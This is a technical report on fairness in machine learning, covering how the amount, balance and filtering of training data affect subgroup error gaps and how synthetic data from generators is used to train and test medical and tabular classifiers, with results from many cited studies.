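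Chen and colleagues tested this on US census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut that gap by 40%. But from fitted curves, the researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help, which would mean adding a feature rather than more people.

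The largest group does not always get the best predictions. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, even though they made up 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%.

### The same remedy with good and bad labels

Chen and colleagues left out of their analysis biased labels, which can make extra data look more useful than it is. Suppose a hiring model learns from 2,000 past applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In both groups, noise and bias cause it to miss 10% of qualified people. Variance adds 3 percentage points in group A and 6 in group B, and doubling a group's records halves its variance. The model misses 13% of qualified people in A and 16% in B. If the team collects another 1,000 records from B, the miss rate in B falls to 13%, the same as in A.

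Now suppose past managers had marked a fifth of the qualified people in group B as unqualified, all of whom had taken a career break. The model learns to reject everyone in B with a career break and treats the rest as before.

| Share of qualified people the model misses | Group A | Group B, 1,000 records | Group B, 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| Faulty labels, as measured against the records | 13% | 16% | 13% |
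| Faulty labels, in reality | 13% | 33% | 30% |

With faulty labels, the model misses everyone with a career break, who make up a fifth of the group, and 16% of the rest, or about 33% in total. Doubling the data lowers the total only to about 30%. As with the US health program, a test against the same faulty labels would not reveal the problem.

### How much data, and from whom?

Even when the labels are sound, each added record tends to help less than the one before. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error with a formula that separates the value of its own records from the value of everyone's:

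error for group g ≈ a × (records from g)^(−p) + b × (all records)^(−q) + c

The first term represents what the model can learn only from that group's data, and the second represents what it can learn from anyone's. The constant c is the error that remains however much data the team collects. Each group has its own values of a, b and c, and the exponents p and q set how quickly extra records reduce the error.

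Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets and got very different curves. In a set of everyday pictures, the error on animals depended almost entirely on the number of animal pictures, with p at 0.47, so doubling the animal pictures would cut the error by about 28%. For skin-lesion images from patients aged 55 and over, p was 0.20. Doubling those images would cut the error by only 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as many. Adding images of older patients also reduced the error for younger patients, but adding images of younger patients hardly reduced it for older ones. The researchers warn against reading the fitted numbers too literally, since quite different values can fit the same results.

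The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget among groups. If the groups differ only in size, the split that gives the best average accuracy over the whole population gives a small group more than its share, because each extra record reduces the error more in a group with few records. Each group's share of the data should be proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the records. So even a team that cares only about average accuracy has a reason to oversample minorities, though not necessarily to the point of equal numbers.

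In the experiments, average error rose sharply only when a group was nearly absent from the training data. For the skin lesions, this happened when less than 20% of the images came from older patients. At less extreme proportions, average error barely changed, while the errors for individual groups changed considerably. A team can therefore often give the group with worse results a larger share of the training data with little loss of overall accuracy.

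A team that can't collect more records from a group can give the existing ones extra weight in training. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when the group was very small, but less than starting with a well-chosen mix of data. On two datasets it had little effect, and on a third, of book reviews, it increased the error. Heavy weights make a model depend strongly on a few people, which increases variance.

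The researchers also tested whether a small pilot could show how to spend the rest of the budget. They used 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books to fit the curves, then used the curves to choose the mix for a new training set. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal numbers or population shares did. But the recommended mix varied widely with the pilot sample. Across ten different samples, the recommended share of history reviews in a new set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

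### Why balancing often changes little

Recent work has found many cases where a group's share of the training data hardly matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on general data and trained them further on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none from that source.

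The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Some groups gained nothing even though they were rare in the original data, or the model had started out performing badly on them. Alloula and colleagues also cite studies in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed flat or fell as the share of women rose, and one that attributes unequal accuracy to the task being harder for some groups, which balancing the data would not change.

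Their own explanation is based on how a model represents its inputs. Before giving an answer, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. If two groups' images with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, what the model learns from one group applies to the other. If the lists differ, the model needs examples from both. The researchers showed this with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. Leaving out red digits did little harm, because colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even, but leaving out digits below five sharply reduced accuracy on those digits.

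They also proved a limit for the case where only the last layer of the network changes. Let ε be the largest difference between two groups, among examples with the same label, in the probability that an example's internal representation falls in any given set. Changing the groups' shares of the training data can then change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This limit is loose in practice. In the digit experiment, ε was roughly 0.08 for colour, which would allow a change of 16 percentage points, yet accuracy barely moved. Better evidence comes from real datasets, where the groups with the most distinct representations were also the most sensitive to their share of the data.

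For two large X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect. Balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect a wider range of images than to equalise the numbers of men and women. But the study compared broad groups, such as white and non-white patients, so it could have missed a smaller group that needs more data. It also moved a fixed number of records between groups rather than adding new ones. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

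### New sources and new hospitals

Extra records often have to come from another source, such as a second hospital with different scanners, patients and ways of recording a diagnosis. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) found that adding such data can lower overall accuracy and make results worse for the worst-off subgroup. A larger dataset helps the model, but differences between the sources, known as distribution shift, hurt it, and either effect can be stronger. The paper recommends measuring how much a new source differs from the existing data before adding it.

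A finished model can also become less fair when another hospital uses it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that medical imaging models use signs of a patient's race, sex or age as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Training methods that discourage these shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement often did not carry over to data from new hospitals. The models that stayed fairest there tended to be those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics. A hospital that buys a model therefore needs to test it on its own patients, even if the developer has shown that it was fair elsewhere.

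### What filters remove from web data

Developers of language models and image-text models start with billions of web pages, so they shape the data by filtering pages rather than selecting people. A filter can create a representation gap even if the original collection was broad. Suppose a collection has 80 million captioned pictures from the United States and 20 million from India, and that 95% of the American captions and 30% of the Indian ones are in English. Keeping only English captions leaves 76 million American pictures and 6 million Indian ones, so India's share falls from 20% to about 7%.

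Pouget and colleagues (2024) found in *No Filter* that filtering training data to English made image-text models worse at recognising scenes from poorer households and landmarks from around the world. Standard tests did not reveal the damage because they consist mainly of Western pictures, and the filtering improved scores on them. Training on worldwide data first and then on English data recovered much of the loss while keeping good scores on the standard tests.

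Filters for "high-quality" text can favour some English speakers over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for its language model GPT-3 and ran it on articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. A developer can check for this before training by running the filter on text from known groups and comparing how much of each group's writing it keeps.

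## Can synthetic data fill gaps in the training data?

A team that cannot find more people from a small group can train a model, called a generator, to produce artificial records of people like them. Researchers have tested this mainly on medical images, because privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to pool their data and some combinations of disease, age and ethnicity are rare everywhere. In most of these tests, synthetic data narrowed the gaps between groups but did not close them, and in a few it widened them.

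### From generator to training set

Most recent image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to real images, and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new image, step by step. Developers also supply a description of each training image, so the model learns which features go with which words. A user can then request a certain kind of image, which researchers call conditioning the generator.

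*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step method for filling gaps in chest X-ray training data with synthetic images from a generator called RoentGen-v2.

1. They took Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, and trained it further on about 67,000 X-rays from a Boston hospital.
2. They conditioned it on group and diagnosis. The description of each X-ray gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings.
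3. They sampled the scarce combinations. For each real report they requested eight images, one for every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups, at an age within five years of the original patient's.
4. They filtered the output. Other models, trained on real X-rays, estimated the sex, race and age of the "patient" in each image. The team kept an image only if the sex and race matched the request and the age was within seven years of it. It dropped a request if three further attempts failed.
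5. They used the images to train a disease classifier, either by mixing them with real X-rays (augmentation) or by training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards (synthetic pretraining).

The filter rejected 58,558 of the 623,712 requests, or 9.4%, nearly always because the race did not match. That left 565,154 images.

| Group | Real X-rays | Synthetic X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,728 |
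| Black | 13,685 | 155,653 |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,870 |
| Asian | 2,452 | 97,903 |

The design implies that the team split its requests equally, which would give each group 155,928. On that assumption, the generator failed on 37% of the requests for Asian patients and on less than 0.2% of the others. Moroianu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of real Asian patients, so the generator was least reliable for the group that most needed extra images.

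The filter checked the patient's characteristics but not the disease. AUROC, a common measure of how well a classifier detects disease, is the probability that it scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An existing classifier had an average AUROC of 0.88 for five diseases on real X-rays and 0.81 on RoentGen-v2's, so some of the synthetic images probably do not show the disease on their label.

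### What a generator adds to copying

A simpler way to enlarge a group is to duplicate its records. This amounts to giving those records extra weight in training, and it adds no information about people in the group who are missing from the data.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, dates from 2002 and goes one step further. It picks a record from the scarce group, finds a similar record in the same group, and creates a new one at a random point between them:

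new record = x + u × (x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

When u is 0.5, combining the records of a 30-year-old who earns $20,000 and a 40-year-old who earns $30,000 produces a record of a 35-year-old who earns $25,000. This method suits tables of numbers but not images, because the average of two chest X-rays is a blurred overlay of both.

A generator can produce combinations of features that no real record contains. But Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, point out that with unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding synthetic records has exactly the same effect as giving the real ones more weight. Any advantage over weighting must come from filling in sparse regions of the data when real records are few, or from what the generator learned elsewhere. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on a vast number of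 ordinary images before it was trained on X-rays.

### Early results from three medical tasks

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of this approach on microscope images, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, reported in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*.

The microscope images came from five hospitals that stain their samples differently, and the task was to spot breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers trained a classifier on equal parts real and synthetic images and also altered the colours at random, an older technique. Among the hospitals in the training data, this cut the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy by 20 percentage points. At a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy was 48.5% higher, in relative terms, than after training on unaltered real images. It was only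 3.2% higher than with the colour changes alone, so most of the improvement there did not require synthetic images.

For chest X-rays, a classifier trained only on synthetic images did best. On X-rays from a different collection, its average AUROC was 5.2% higher than when it was trained on real images, and the gap between men and women was 44.6% smaller. On the original collection, the gap between races was 31.7% smaller. Balancing the images by sex or race cannot explain this, because the researchers conditioned the generator on the diagnosis alone. They suggest that synthetic images make a classifier rely less on accidental patterns in the real ones.

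The skin experiment balanced the groups. The researchers removed photographs until the training set had at most 100 from the less common sex, had the generator produce images for a given diagnosis and sex, and trained a classifier on three synthetic images for every real one. The classifier's true positive rate for the three most dangerous conditions, all skin cancers, rose by 27.3% on patients like those in the training data and by 63.5% on Australian patients. Among the Australians, the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. Duplicating records narrowed the gaps only slightly.

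That result looks better in the Australian test than it might elsewhere, because the generator had trained on unlabelled photographs from the same Australian source and the sex that was scarce in training was the more common one in the test. Three dermatologists judged only about half of a sample of 488 synthetic photographs good enough for a diagnosis.

### Mixing the data or training in two stages

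Ktena and colleagues mixed real and synthetic images. Moroianu and colleagues compared this method, called augmentation, with pretraining on synthetic images, using more than 137,000 real X-rays from the Boston hospital and four other collections. Compared with a classifier trained on real X-rays alone, augmentation raised AUROC by an average of 2.7% and pretraining raised it by 6.5%. At the Boston hospital, augmentation made almost no difference (0.770 against 0.772), while pretraining raised AUROC to 0.798.

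The researchers also calculated an underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the classifier labels as having no finding. The table shows the gaps between the best- and worst-served subgroups. AUROC gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1, and underdiagnosis gaps are in percentage points.

| Test data and subgroups | AUROC gap, real data only | AUROC gap, pretrained | Underdiagnosis gap, real data only | Underdiagnosis gap, pretrained |
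|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Boston, sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 43.4 | 34.6 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 60.3 | 49.0 |

Pretraining cut the underdiagnosis gap in all six comparisons, by 19.3% on average. But in PadChest, a Spanish collection, the underdiagnosis rates of the best- and worst-served groups remained 49 percentage points apart.

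The AUROC gap between sex-and-race groups in Boston did not change, and the gap between sex-and-age groups in PadChest widened. The widening may be due to chance, since the margins of error before and after overlap. Some of the improvements may be due to chance for the same reason, including the fall in Boston's underdiagnosis gap between sex-and-race groups. The evidence of improvement is stronger for sex-and-age groups in CheXpert, where the 95% range for the underdiagnosis gap was 41.5 to 45.3 points before and 32.5 to 36.7 after.

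AUROC rose for every subgroup except Asian women in Boston, for whom the change was not statistically significant. Pretraining therefore narrowed the gaps without making the classifier worse for the best-served patients. Poor synthetic images of Asian patients may explain the exception, although the group's small size also makes a change hard to detect.

Classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps between sex-and-age groups, though their AUROC was lower. The pretrained classifiers had a final round of training on unbalanced real X-rays, which probably brought some of the imbalance back.

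### Does the balance matter, or only the extra images?

RoentGen-v2's images were both balanced and numerous, so its results don't show which of the two helped. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues separated the two effects in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (July 2026). They tested a classifier for detecting COVID-19 in slices of chest CT scans, and compared its performance across ten subgroups (two sexes in each of five age bands). They generated 40,000 balanced slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of true and false positives and negatives, and is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing.

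| Training data | Average over subgroups | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced selection of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52 |

(The paper gives two averages for the last classifier, 0.805 and 0.83.)

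Adding synthetic slices to the real ones hurt performance when the team had only 500 real slices, and began to improve the average score at around 20,000 real slices. Pretraining on synthetic slices used almost the same data as the failed mixture of 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices, yet it tripled the worst subgroup's score compared with training on all the real slices.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to which data the classifier is trained on last. In the mixture, synthetic slices outnumber real ones by 80 to 1, so the classifier adapts to the generator's quirks and there are too few real slices to correct this. In two-stage training, the classifier first learns general features of a scan from the synthetic slices. Training on the real slices then adjusts its decisions, in steps a tenth as large so that it keeps what it has learned.

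The balance of the synthetic data also mattered. The researchers pretrained other classifiers on synthetic slices with the same uneven mix of ages and sexes as the real data. These classifiers did worse on average than the one trained only on real slices, no matter how many real slices the researchers added afterwards. So adding synthetic data was not enough by itself, at least with this generator.

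The paper describes its result as a hundredfold reduction in real data, since the pretrained classifier did better with 585 real slices than the other classifier did with 58,499. But the generator had itself been trained on 62,829 real slices, each with a diagnosis, sex and age band. If those are counted, the pretrained classifier depended on more real data than the other one. The same correction applies to RoentGen-v2. Its classifiers matched the real-data baseline with fewer than 10,000 real X-rays in the second stage, but a generator had already used about 67,000. The reduction could be real for a second hospital that downloads the finished generator and has only a few hundred scans of its own. Ibrahim and colleagues have published their generator, but they tested it on a single dataset.

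The results call for caution for two further reasons. The paper describes the slices used to train the generator as the held-out set for these experiments. If the classifiers were tested on those slices, the synthetic images could have leaked information about the test patients and raised the classifiers' scores. The "balanced" slices may also have been less balanced than intended. A separate model's estimates of age band matched the requested band for only 33% to 37% of synthetic slices, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five bands. Either that model was poor at judging age or the generator was poor at depicting it.

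### Why imbalance creates a gap

Ma and colleagues published a mathematical account of these effects in November 2026. In terms of the hiring example, they divide the data into four cells: qualified and unqualified people in group A, and the same in group B. The model does not see applicants' groups and selects anyone whose estimated chance of being qualified is at least 50%.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of imbalance. In prevalence imbalance, a smaller share of group B is qualified. In group-size imbalance, group B has fewer people. Either can lower the true positive rate in group B, even if the dataset is very large, because the model fits one rule to everybody and most of the data comes from people other than qualified members of group B.

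Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. The odds of being qualified are then 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the ratio between them, OR, is 4. To give group B the same base rate as group A, a team must quadruple the number of qualified people in group B. For applicants with a given set of features, this multiplies the odds of being qualified by

1 + (OR − 1) × ω

where ω is group B's share of the qualified people who have those features. Imagine a type of CV for which 30% of applicants are qualified, all of them from group B. Before balancing, the model rejects everyone with that CV. Balancing multiplies the odds by 4, from 0.43 to 1.71, so the estimate rises from 30% to 63% and the model selects them all. If all the qualified people with a certain CV come from group A, ω is 0 and nothing changes.

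In this example, only 30% of the applicants newly selected after balancing are actually qualified, so balancing raises group B's true positive rate but also adds false positives.

From this reasoning, Ma and colleagues derive a minimum size for the equal opportunity gap. For prevalence imbalance it is

gap ≥ K × log(1 + 4 × (1 − α) × (π_A − π_B))

Here α is group A's share of the population, and π_A and π_B are the two base rates. K depends on the people just below the cut-off. It is larger when many qualified people fall there and when group B is over-represented among them. For group-size imbalance, the minimum is

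gap ≥ K × c′ × (α − ½)

The factor c′ measures how strongly extra people from group B would raise the model's estimates just below the cut-off. It is positive only if people from group B in that region are more likely to be qualified than people from group A with the same features.

The theory gives no general value for K, so these formulas explain what drives the gap but don't predict its size. If group B is no more common among qualified people near the cut-off than among other qualified people, K is zero and the formulas guarantee no gap. This is consistent with Alloula and colleagues' finding that a group's share of the data matters little when the groups look alike to the model.

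### The price of an imperfect generator

Full balancing enlarges every cell to the size of the largest one. Under the theory's conditions, it reduces the equal opportunity gap by at least

K × h − C × √ε

where h adds up the benefits of equalising base rates, group sizes and the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. The last term is the cost of using synthetic people instead of real ones, and C is a constant. For each cell, the generator's error is the largest difference between the real and synthetic probabilities of any set of features. To get ε, each cell's error counts in proportion to the share of the final dataset that consists of synthetic records from that cell.

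A dataset might have 2,000 qualified and 3,000 unqualified people in group A, and 1,000 qualified and 3,000 unqualified people in group B. Full balancing adds 1,000 qualified people to group A and 2,000 to group B, for a total of 12,000. If the generator's error is 0.06 for qualified people in group A and 0.12 for those in group B, ε is (1,000 × 0.06 + 2,000 × 0.12) / 12,000, or 0.025. Qualified people in group B account for most of this, because they need the most synthetic records and the generator has the fewest examples of them to learn from. The penalty grows with the square root of ε, so halving it requires cutting ε to a quarter.

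Even with a perfect generator, fully balancing the data may leave a gap between the groups. Balancing equalises the number of qualified people in each group but not their characteristics. If qualified people in group B more often have unusual careers, one rule for everybody can still miss more of them. A classifier trained on the original data may also be more accurate for the real population, which is not balanced in this way.

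Ma and colleagues therefore propose searching for the best amount of synthetic data to add to each cell. Their method, ACASA, starts with none and tries small changes to one cell at a time. It tests each option on real records held out of training. It then picks the option that most reduces the equal opportunity gap without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount, and stops when no change helps enough.

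### Evidence from tables of data

The same paper tests these ideas on tabular data, the usual form of hiring, lending and welfare records. The first experiment used simulated people with 15 features each, in cells of the same sizes as in the example above. The test set had 5,000 people in each cell, so every cell counts equally in the accuracy figures. The results are averages over 200 runs.

| Method | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
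|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Full balancing, extra weight | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| ACASA, extra weight | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

Choosing the amounts well helped more than replacing weights with synthetic records. In the simulations, balancing gave unstable results when the researchers reduced the number of qualified people in group B to as few as 30.

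The second test used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending within two years, with men and women as the two groups. Ma and colleagues compared extra weights, SMOTE and a diffusion model over 100 random splits of the data. With all three methods, full balancing narrowed the equal opportunity gap, and ACASA narrowed it further. When the loss of accuracy was limited, SMOTE and the diffusion model produced similar gaps, so the more complex diffusion model had no clear advantage on this six-feature dataset.

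The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each sex to bring the gap below a chosen limit. With these cut-offs, full balancing sometimes performed worse than no balancing, while ACASA performed better than both. This evidence covers one real dataset and two groups at a time. The theory does not yet extend to combinations of groups, such as women over 80.

### When the generator has the same gaps

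A generator learns from the unbalanced data it is supposed to correct. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, showed that adding generated images can worsen bias. They trained classifiers to tell apart five skin diseases, five chest X-ray categories, or brain scans with and without dementia. Only 10.6% of the skin images showed dark skin. They then added synthetic images from either an ordinary version of Stable Diffusion or FairGen, their own modified generator.

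| Equal opportunity gap (paper's scale) | Real data only | With Stable Diffusion images | With FairGen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, by skin tone | 7.56 | 8.19 | 2.70 |
| Brain scans, by age | 1.68 | 1.87 | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Ordinary augmentation widened the gap for skin and brain images but narrowed it for X-rays. For skin photographs, it also increased the difference in selection rates from 18.2 to 25.0, whereas FairGen reduced the difference to 4.5.

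FairGen samples rare combinations of group and disease more often during training and penalises the generator if its images are too alike. It also learns from doctors, who compared pairs of images and chose the one that better showed the requested disease. Their judgement matters because a disease can look different in different groups. Psoriasis is often salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin, so images from a generator that only darkened the skin around a pink patch would train a classifier to look for the wrong colour.

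The method also gives some images more weight when training the classifier, so better images may not explain the whole improvement. In tests on three other datasets, FairGen did well on some fairness measures but not all.

A generator has very little to learn from in the smallest subgroups. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, found that the rarest combinations of age, sex and race in the Boston X-rays used for RoentGen-v2 had between 47 and 92 training images, from 26 to 48 patients. Many of these combinations had no examples of a given rare disease, and duplicating or weighting images cannot help when there are none.

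Their generator, CompDiff, handles age, sex and race separately from the medical text and then combines them. It can try to generate an image of an Asian woman over 80 by drawing on what it learned from other Asian patients, other women and other people over 80. To test this, the researchers removed 16 subgroups from the training data, eight at a time, and used three generators to produce images of them. Two radiologists then rated the images without knowing their source.

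| Source of image | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with the requested findings (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 |
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 |

FairDiffusion, which weights groups differently during training, made images nearly as realistic as CompDiff's. But for these unseen patients, neither FairDiffusion nor RoentGen-v2 scored above the neutral midpoint of the scale for how well images matched the requested findings. A synthetic X-ray can therefore look realistic and still have the wrong label.

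It is hard to prove that generators are always worst for the rarest groups, although RoentGen-v2's trouble with Asian patients fits that pattern. The usual measure of image quality compares the statistics of real and synthetic images, and it gives worse scores when either set is small. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore warn against using their *CompDiff* results to rank subgroups by image quality.

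Better images produced somewhat better classifiers. Training on CompDiff's images alone gave an average AUROC of 0.796 on the Boston X-rays, compared with 0.785 for RoentGen-v2's. Pretraining on CompDiff's images also tended to help the groups for which the RoentGen-v2 classifiers did worst. Mixing the synthetic images with real X-rays gave no consistent benefit, which is further evidence for two-stage training.

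A generator cannot correct biased labels, because it reproduces the labels it learned from. Patients from small subgroups also face a privacy risk, because a generator whose training data includes only a few dozen people from a subgroup may reproduce one person's data almost exactly. Ktena et al. and Moroianu et al. both list this memorisation as an unsolved problem.

### Language models that train on their own text

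Developers also use language models to write training text, and generated text on the web ends up in the data for later models. Earlier research found that a model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually loses rare words and facts, which researchers call model collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026) tested whether bias also grows.

The researchers started with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained it on 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then received the opening of each biography, about 30 words or parts of words, and wrote the rest. They trained the model on these completed biographies, had it write a new set, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they gave it real biographies and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. Their bias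 score combines the equal opportunity gaps between men and women across all the professions.

| Round | Bias score | Accuracy on professions | General knowledge test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% | 16.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% | 13.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 79.7% | 39.5% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 80.5% | 35.5% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 81.9% | 33.8% | 11.5 |
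| 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% | 10.6 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. It improved in every round while the bias score rose by almost half. In the first round, the other two measures did not show the problem either. The model moved further towards existing stereotypes, recognising nurses more reliably when they were women and professors more reliably when they were men.

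The improvement in perplexity may only mean that the model's own writing had become more predictable. Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on each round's training text, which was largely the model's own writing from the first round on. The general knowledge test did show the damage from the second round onwards, so bias grew unnoticed for only a short time.

The outcome was different in a second version of the experiment, in which the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The bias score rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, accuracy on professions had dropped to 71.7%, and the score on the multiple-choice knowledge test was 24.6%, about what guessing would give. The gap between men and women had narrowed again largely because the model had become worse at the task.

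Bias still grew, though less steadily, when each round started from a fresh copy of the model instead of the one trained in the previous round. The experiment was harsher than ordinary practice because it replaced the whole training set every round and used a very small model. Other studies of model collapse have found that keeping enough human writing in the training data can prevent or slow the decline in quality. Proskurina and colleagues did not test whether this also limits the growth in bias.

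## Can synthetic data stand in for people missing from a test set?

A generator can also produce cases for testing a model. If a hospital's test set contains only 40 women over 80 with a disease, the model's measured true positive rate for them could be off by 12 percentage points in either direction. The hospital could use a generator to create several thousand artificial women over 80 with the disease and measure the rate on them instead. The new estimate would look much more precise, but it would be right only if the model missed artificial patients about as often as real ones.

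### How 3S Testing works

3S Testing, short for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing, applies this idea to tables of data. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps:

1. Train a generator on the real test set.
2. Use it to produce many records of people in the chosen subgroup.
3. Run the model on those records and compare its predictions with their labels.

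The researchers acknowledge that this adds "no new information". The generator can still help because it learns from everyone in the test set, not only the small subgroup. If education and working hours affect income in much the same way for older Black adults as for other people, the other people's records help predict what more records of older Black adults would look like. If the relationship differs, the synthetic records may hide the difference that the test was meant to find.

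The researchers tried the method on five medical and financial datasets and checked its estimates against a large, separate set of real records. For subgroups defined by two characteristics, such as Black men, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the real test set alone. That is a clear improvement, but an error of 12 points can still hide a serious gap.

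The method can also imitate a distribution shift. The researchers trained models on US cancer records and used 3S Testing to predict the models' accuracy on British patients, assuming they knew only some of those patients' features, such as age. The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 points when accuracy on the US test set was used as the estimate.

To show how uncertain an estimate is, 3S Testing trains several generators from different random starting points. Each generator produces a synthetic test set, and the uncertainty interval is the average score across these sets plus or minus two standard deviations. For example, if the scores from five generators are 78%, 78%, 80%, 81% and 83%, the interval runs from about 76% to 84%. In the experiments, intervals from five or ten generators were narrower than those from standard resampling of the real test set,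 and contained the reference value more often.

However, all the generators learn from the same real people. If the 40 women in the hospital's test set are easy to diagnose, every generator will learn from easy cases, and the resulting scores may be close together but too high. The interval measures how much the result depends on the generator's starting point, but not how much it depends on which patients entered the test set. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when a subgroup has only a few real cases.

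### A trial on chest scans

In a July 2026 paper, Ibrahim and colleagues used synthetic CT slices to test COVID-19 classifiers as well as to train them. They scored five classifiers trained on real slices on three kinds of test set: a reference set of 71,037 real slices from 746 patients, a small set of 16,761 real slices from 187 patients, and synthetic sets as large as the reference. For each set, they ranked the subgroups from best served to worst and compared the order with the reference ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

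| | Small real set | Synthetic sets |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, Matthews coefficient | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation, true positive rate | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average error in the coefficient, subgroups with under 1,500 slices in the small set | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| Average error in the coefficient, other subgroups | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Only seven of the ten subgroups had enough data to rank, but seven items have 5,040 possible orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The synthetic sets were much less reliable for estimating the size of the gaps. In subgroups with plenty of real data, the synthetic sets' error was about as large as the small real set's error in its sparsest subgroups. The researchers suggest using synthetic data to find the subgroups that need attention, and real data to measure performance wherever there is enough of it.

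The dividing line of 1,500 slices amounts to only about 17 people, because each patient in the small set contributed about 90 slices.

The result has two weaknesses. First, the researchers pooled the generator's 62,829 training slices with 24,969 others and divided them between the reference set and the small real set. About 72% of the pool was the generator's training data, and the share in the reference set was probably similar. The synthetic sets may have matched the reference set partly because the generator was trained on the same patients. Second, the comparison was uneven, since the generator was trained on 644 patients and the small real set contained 187. A fairer trial would train the generator on only those 187 patients and keep the reference patients out of its training.

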